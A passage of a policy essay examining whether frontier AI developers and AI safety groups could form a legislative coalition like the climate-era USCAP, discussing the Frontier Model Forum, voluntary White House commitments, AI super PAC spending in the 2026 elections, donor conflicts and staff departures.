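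This benefit is small compared with what developers want to avoid. Exelon expected the House climate bill to increase its revenue by more than $1 billion a year, and free allowances were worth similarly large sums to other companies. A free evaluation might save a frontier developer a few million dollars, while a blocked release could cost it billions. Legislators who want a real power to block releases probably cannot win developers' support for it this way. They could still offer fair hearings, published criteria and quick decisions, which would protect developers from arbitrary treatment and leave the government able to stop a dangerous model.

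## Whether developers and safety groups form a coalition

Anthropic wrote its 2026 draft bill itself and showed it to members of Congress in confidence. By contrast, USCAP's companies and environmental groups settled their differences before publishing a single text that they all supported. No organisation appears to have brought developers and safety groups together as members to write a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

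Two efforts came fairly close to such a coalition. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, admits both companies and non-profits, but it writes guidance instead of bills. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from it in 2020 because it saw no sign that the Partnership was changing how companies behaved. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, replaced their competing California ballot proposals with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They agreed on legislative text, but OpenAI was the only developer involved and the proposal did not deal with catastrophic risk.

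Developers and safety groups have supported the same frontier AI bills separately. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it to a legislator and helping to draft and promote it. The non-profits Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Action California sponsored SB 53. Anthropic was not a sponsor, but by Amodei's account it gave the bill's author its own draft, and it endorsed the bill near the end of the legislative process.

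Under this looser arrangement, safety groups can criticise a bill's compromises because they never promised a developer that they would defend them. But each developer can also take its objections to legislators privately, where safety groups cannot answer them, whereas USCAP's oil companies had to state their terms directly to EDF and NRDC.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers have their own joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and its *Membership* page listed the same six companies in June 2025. Members must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which rules out safety groups. They must also publish their guidelines for assessing risks and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release.

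The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that the Forum does not lobby, although American tax law would allow an industry association of its type to do so. The Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies share information with one another, governments and outside researchers. It concentrates on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board. Members promise to fund the Forum for at least three years, a firmer commitment than USCAP asked for, but they have less reason to leave because the Forum does not campaign for laws that would cost them money.

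The Forum can still influence regulation. Its website has a section for the Forum's public comments, and it has a workstream on the safety frameworks that developers publish. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices into those frameworks. If the Forum's members agree on a practice, California developers may have to address it in a document the state can enforce. That could spread good methods quickly, but it also gives companies a say in their own legal duties through a body whose board has no seats for safety groups.

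### Promises to two presidents

Seven companies also made joint promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. They said they would have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. The White House (2024) counted 15 companies that had made such commitments by the end of 2023, and Apple joined them the following July. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, built on these promises.

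On 29 September 2026, Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

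The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than a general promise of good conduct, but a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

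The 2023 commitments and the Accord are agreements between companies and a president, so neither is evidence of a coalition with safety groups. Unlike USCAP, which asked Congress to bind its members, these companies promised to restrain themselves. Basu noted that the Accord contains only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", and its supporters disagree about what should follow. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Legislators who agree with Amodei could write the Accord's audits into law, but those who agree with Sacks may decide that a law is unnecessary.

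### Rival political networks

The developers' leaders are on opposite sides in elections. Much of their money goes to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In July, Stan (2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*) described the industry's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who promote them.

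Campaign filings show that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the network's donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift for policy work can free up other money for campaigns.

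One of the two networks wants Congress to override state AI laws and the other was set up to oppose it, so they are not allies, but some critics see them as parts of the same problem. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and a small group of executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center argued that such spending drowns out ordinary voters whichever policies the donors prefer. That is a reasonable objection to how both companies' leaders seek influence.

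Anthropic has put its own money into political advocacy, while the best-documented link between OpenAI and Leading the Future is Brockman's personal donation. However, Public First's aims are more consistent with Anthropic's public support for regulation than Leading the Future's are with OpenAI's.

### What the 2026 elections revealed

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Sataua cited. Five contests give a sense of what the two networks achieved:

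| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Part of $4.8 million for Darline Graham; a pro-data-centre group spent the rest | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
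| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint conceded |

The New York primary was the most direct test, because Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future could claim to have punished him for it, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the network removed one supporter of regulation and probably got another. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. Outside spending on the race exceeded $40 million, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either network.

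Leading the Future then became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million available. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing safe candidates may earn the networks some gratitude in Congress, but it cannot change who is elected.

The AI industry and its cryptocurrency allies did poorly in close races. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that their super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, spending $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Most of that was cryptocurrency money, so the totals are weak evidence about AI spending in particular. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that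 a network can report a high success rate by spending small amounts on races that its candidates were going to win anyway.

Voters may have cared more about data centres than about frontier AI. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also credits opposition to data centres with shaping important races. People who voted against data centres may not support independent evaluators, so safety groups cannot assume that concern about AI safety won Democrats their new majorities.

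USCAP's corporate members could not protect Republican senators from primary challengers, whereas the Public First network can spend money defending politicians who support AI regulation. Bores's defeat suggests that this protection is unreliable. But legislators also have less to fear from Leading the Future than they did before the election, and by October Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A senator who wants to support a strict bill may therefore need less protection than a Republican who supported cap and trade in 2010.

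### Supporting both sides

In September 2009, three USCAP members, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, gave up their places in the US Chamber of Commerce because it was fighting climate legislation. Unlike the oil companies that stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, they stopped funding both sides of the climate fight. Their departures did not lead to a law, but they were better evidence of commitment than another statement of support would have been.

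OpenAI's position has some of the same tension as the oil companies'. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, while Leading the Future, partly funded by Brockman, was campaigning for a federal law that would override state rules. Stan (2026) suggested in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions no longer look contradictory if the industry cares most about who writes the rules.

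That explanation is plausible, but the evidence can be explained without it. Lehane openly wants Congress to adopt a standard based on similar state laws, and a federal law that copied Illinois's audits would give him much of what he has asked for. The conflict is over how strict the law should be. OpenAI called in September for mandatory testing and independent assessment, whereas Leading the Future wants light regulation. A candidate who opposed mandatory testing could benefit from Brockman's donation and then vote against a bill that OpenAI supported.

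Brockman is entitled to spend his own money, and his views may differ from OpenAI's, but few legislators will separate the two when the donor is the company's president. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by publicly stating which of Leading the Future's positions it rejects. Every developer that belongs to a trade association could do the same for the association's positions. TechNet objected to Illinois's audit requirement while Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, so any developer that paid TechNet's fees was funding opposition to audits, as BP was funding opposition to cap and trade.

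### Who pays for the safety groups

In USCAP, negotiating a joint proposal threatened environmental groups' independence more than partners' money did. EDF has long refused donations from the companies it works with, yet it defended the Blueprint because it had spent years negotiating it. Safety groups have no joint text with Anthropic to defend, but money puts their independence at risk because some of their donors have a financial interest in the company.

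Two important donors to AI safety groups were early investors in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provides most of the money that Open Philanthropy distributes. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and donates to other safety organisations. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant.

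Anthropic's employees could soon become even larger donors. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Even a small fraction of that would be far more money than safety groups have ever had.

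A donor can have a conflict of interest without telling a group what to say. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives $5 million a year to a group that wants a law allowing the government to block dangerous models. If the law reduced Anthropic's value by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $50 million, equal to ten years of its grants to the group. The foundation might support the law anyway, especially if it bought the shares to influence a company it considered dangerous. But the group's director can do the same calculation and may decide to spend the year on a less controversial bill.

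Funding decisions also determine which groups survive. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote that its traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. The group wanted mandatory audits and a federal office that could block an AI model if it found the audit unsatisfactory. It had published a full model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, so it did not depend on a developer to write legislation. Its staff of no more than ten had held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

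The donors were not necessarily protecting Anthropic. None of the bills the group helped to edit passed, and the donors may have thought that it was ineffective or that other groups could do the work better. But its case shows why the independence of existing groups is not enough. If donors stop supporting groups with the most demanding proposals, legislators will have a narrower range of proposals to choose from, even if all the remaining groups can speak freely.

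A safety group can also share interests with developers beyond safety rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, joined a coalition led by two senators that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the fund promised to support investment in AI and computing power while protecting national security. Developers would benefit from much of that investment. Joining the coalition is not evidence of capture, since a group can want both faster medical research and strict rules for dangerous models, and working with senators on research may help it pursue those rules.

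### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has investigated the funding of safety groups. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics.

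Encode's Nathan Calvin said that in August, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Calvin replied that Musk was not funding it.

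The lawsuit was an obvious reason to ask about Musk's money, but it is harder to justify asking for messages about a safety bill on those grounds. Even if a subpoena produces nothing useful, a small group has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond, and legislators or former employees might become more careful about what they write to the group. Nothing in the public record of USCAP suggests that its companies treated their environmental partners this way.

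Relations between developers and safety groups are also changeable. Less than a year after this episode, Calvin welcomed OpenAI's support for Illinois's audits, and in October 2026 he was among the critics of Anthropic's draft bill. Encode seems to judge a developer largely by what that developer is asking legislators to do at the time. This is healthier for a safety group than a permanent alliance, but it gives neither side much reason to trust the other.

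### Staff who leave, and Bengio's appeal

Staff moves, as well as money, connect developers with the organisations that scrutinise them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to invest too little in safety. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

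Moves like Benton's can make an evaluator better at its job, because a former employee knows where a company's safety claims are weakest and which internal documents to ask for. But they may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to return. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since it needs their permission to see much of what it evaluates. Benton's criticism of his former employer suggests that these pressures did not silence him, but his case is not evidence of how they affect people who say nothing.

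Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants many more people to leave frontier AI companies. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), dated 8 October 2026, was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with their employer's main goal of making the next model easier to release.

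Bengio also doubted that sufficient regulation would come in time, "even while the companies ask for it". A week earlier he had spoken to the United Nations Security Council about recent AI incidents, and he wrote that Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his. He agreed with much of what they said about the danger but complained that they had not acted on it. Developers and their critics can therefore describe the risk in almost the same words without agreeing on any law or any limit on the developers' work.

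In his appeal, Bengio also told readers that organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to try to build safer AI, needed more people. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero's first $30 million came from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bengio urged Anthropic's staff to leave even though LawZero had support from donors with links to Anthropic. LawZero also became less dependent on these donors in October 2026, when Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work.

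It is unclear whether an exodus would improve the prospects of regulation. If Amodei is right that developers adopt safety practices partly to attract staff, researchers have some power over every developer as long as they are willing to work for one of them. People who leave for good lose that power and their access to inside information, but they can testify to legislators, advise safety groups and criticise a bill without worrying about their employer. Bengio's appeal would do the most good if the people who left had little influence inside, and the most harm if they included the few who could stop a release.

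### Criticising an ally

Safety advocates' public objections to Anthropic's draft are the clearest evidence that they can still oppose a developer they often agree with. Several organisations made detailed criticisms, and Anthropic promised changes in response. A group that depended on Anthropic for access to Congress would have had good reason to complain in private. EDF and NRDC were less free to object in 2009, because attacking their partners' demands would also have meant attacking their own agreement.

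But safety groups risked fairly little by criticising the draft. No legislator had introduced it, so they would not lose a law if it failed, and the FRONTIER Act was already a stronger alternative. Deciding whether to accept the late amendments to SB 53 was harder, because rejecting them might have meant another year with no state law on frontier AI. The groups that sponsored the bill kept supporting it. They may have been right that a weaker law was better than none, but EDF and NRDC reasoned the same way about the House climate bill.

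A group's public criticism is also no evidence about the proposals it never makes. Someone who hopes for a grant from an Anthropic shareholder could criticise a preemption clause with little risk, since many donors who care about AI safety would agree. Questioning whether Anthropic should train frontier models at all would be riskier. Bengio and PauseAI do this in public, but neither has to negotiate bills with Anthropic's lobbyists.

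Outsiders could look for such dependence by comparing what groups ask for before and after they receive a large grant, and by checking whether groups with different donors make different demands. They would need to know who the donors are and how much of a developer each one owns. American law lets many non-profits keep their donors' names private, so safety groups would have to volunteer this information. They have good reason to do so, because they have spent several years asking developers to be more open than the law requires.
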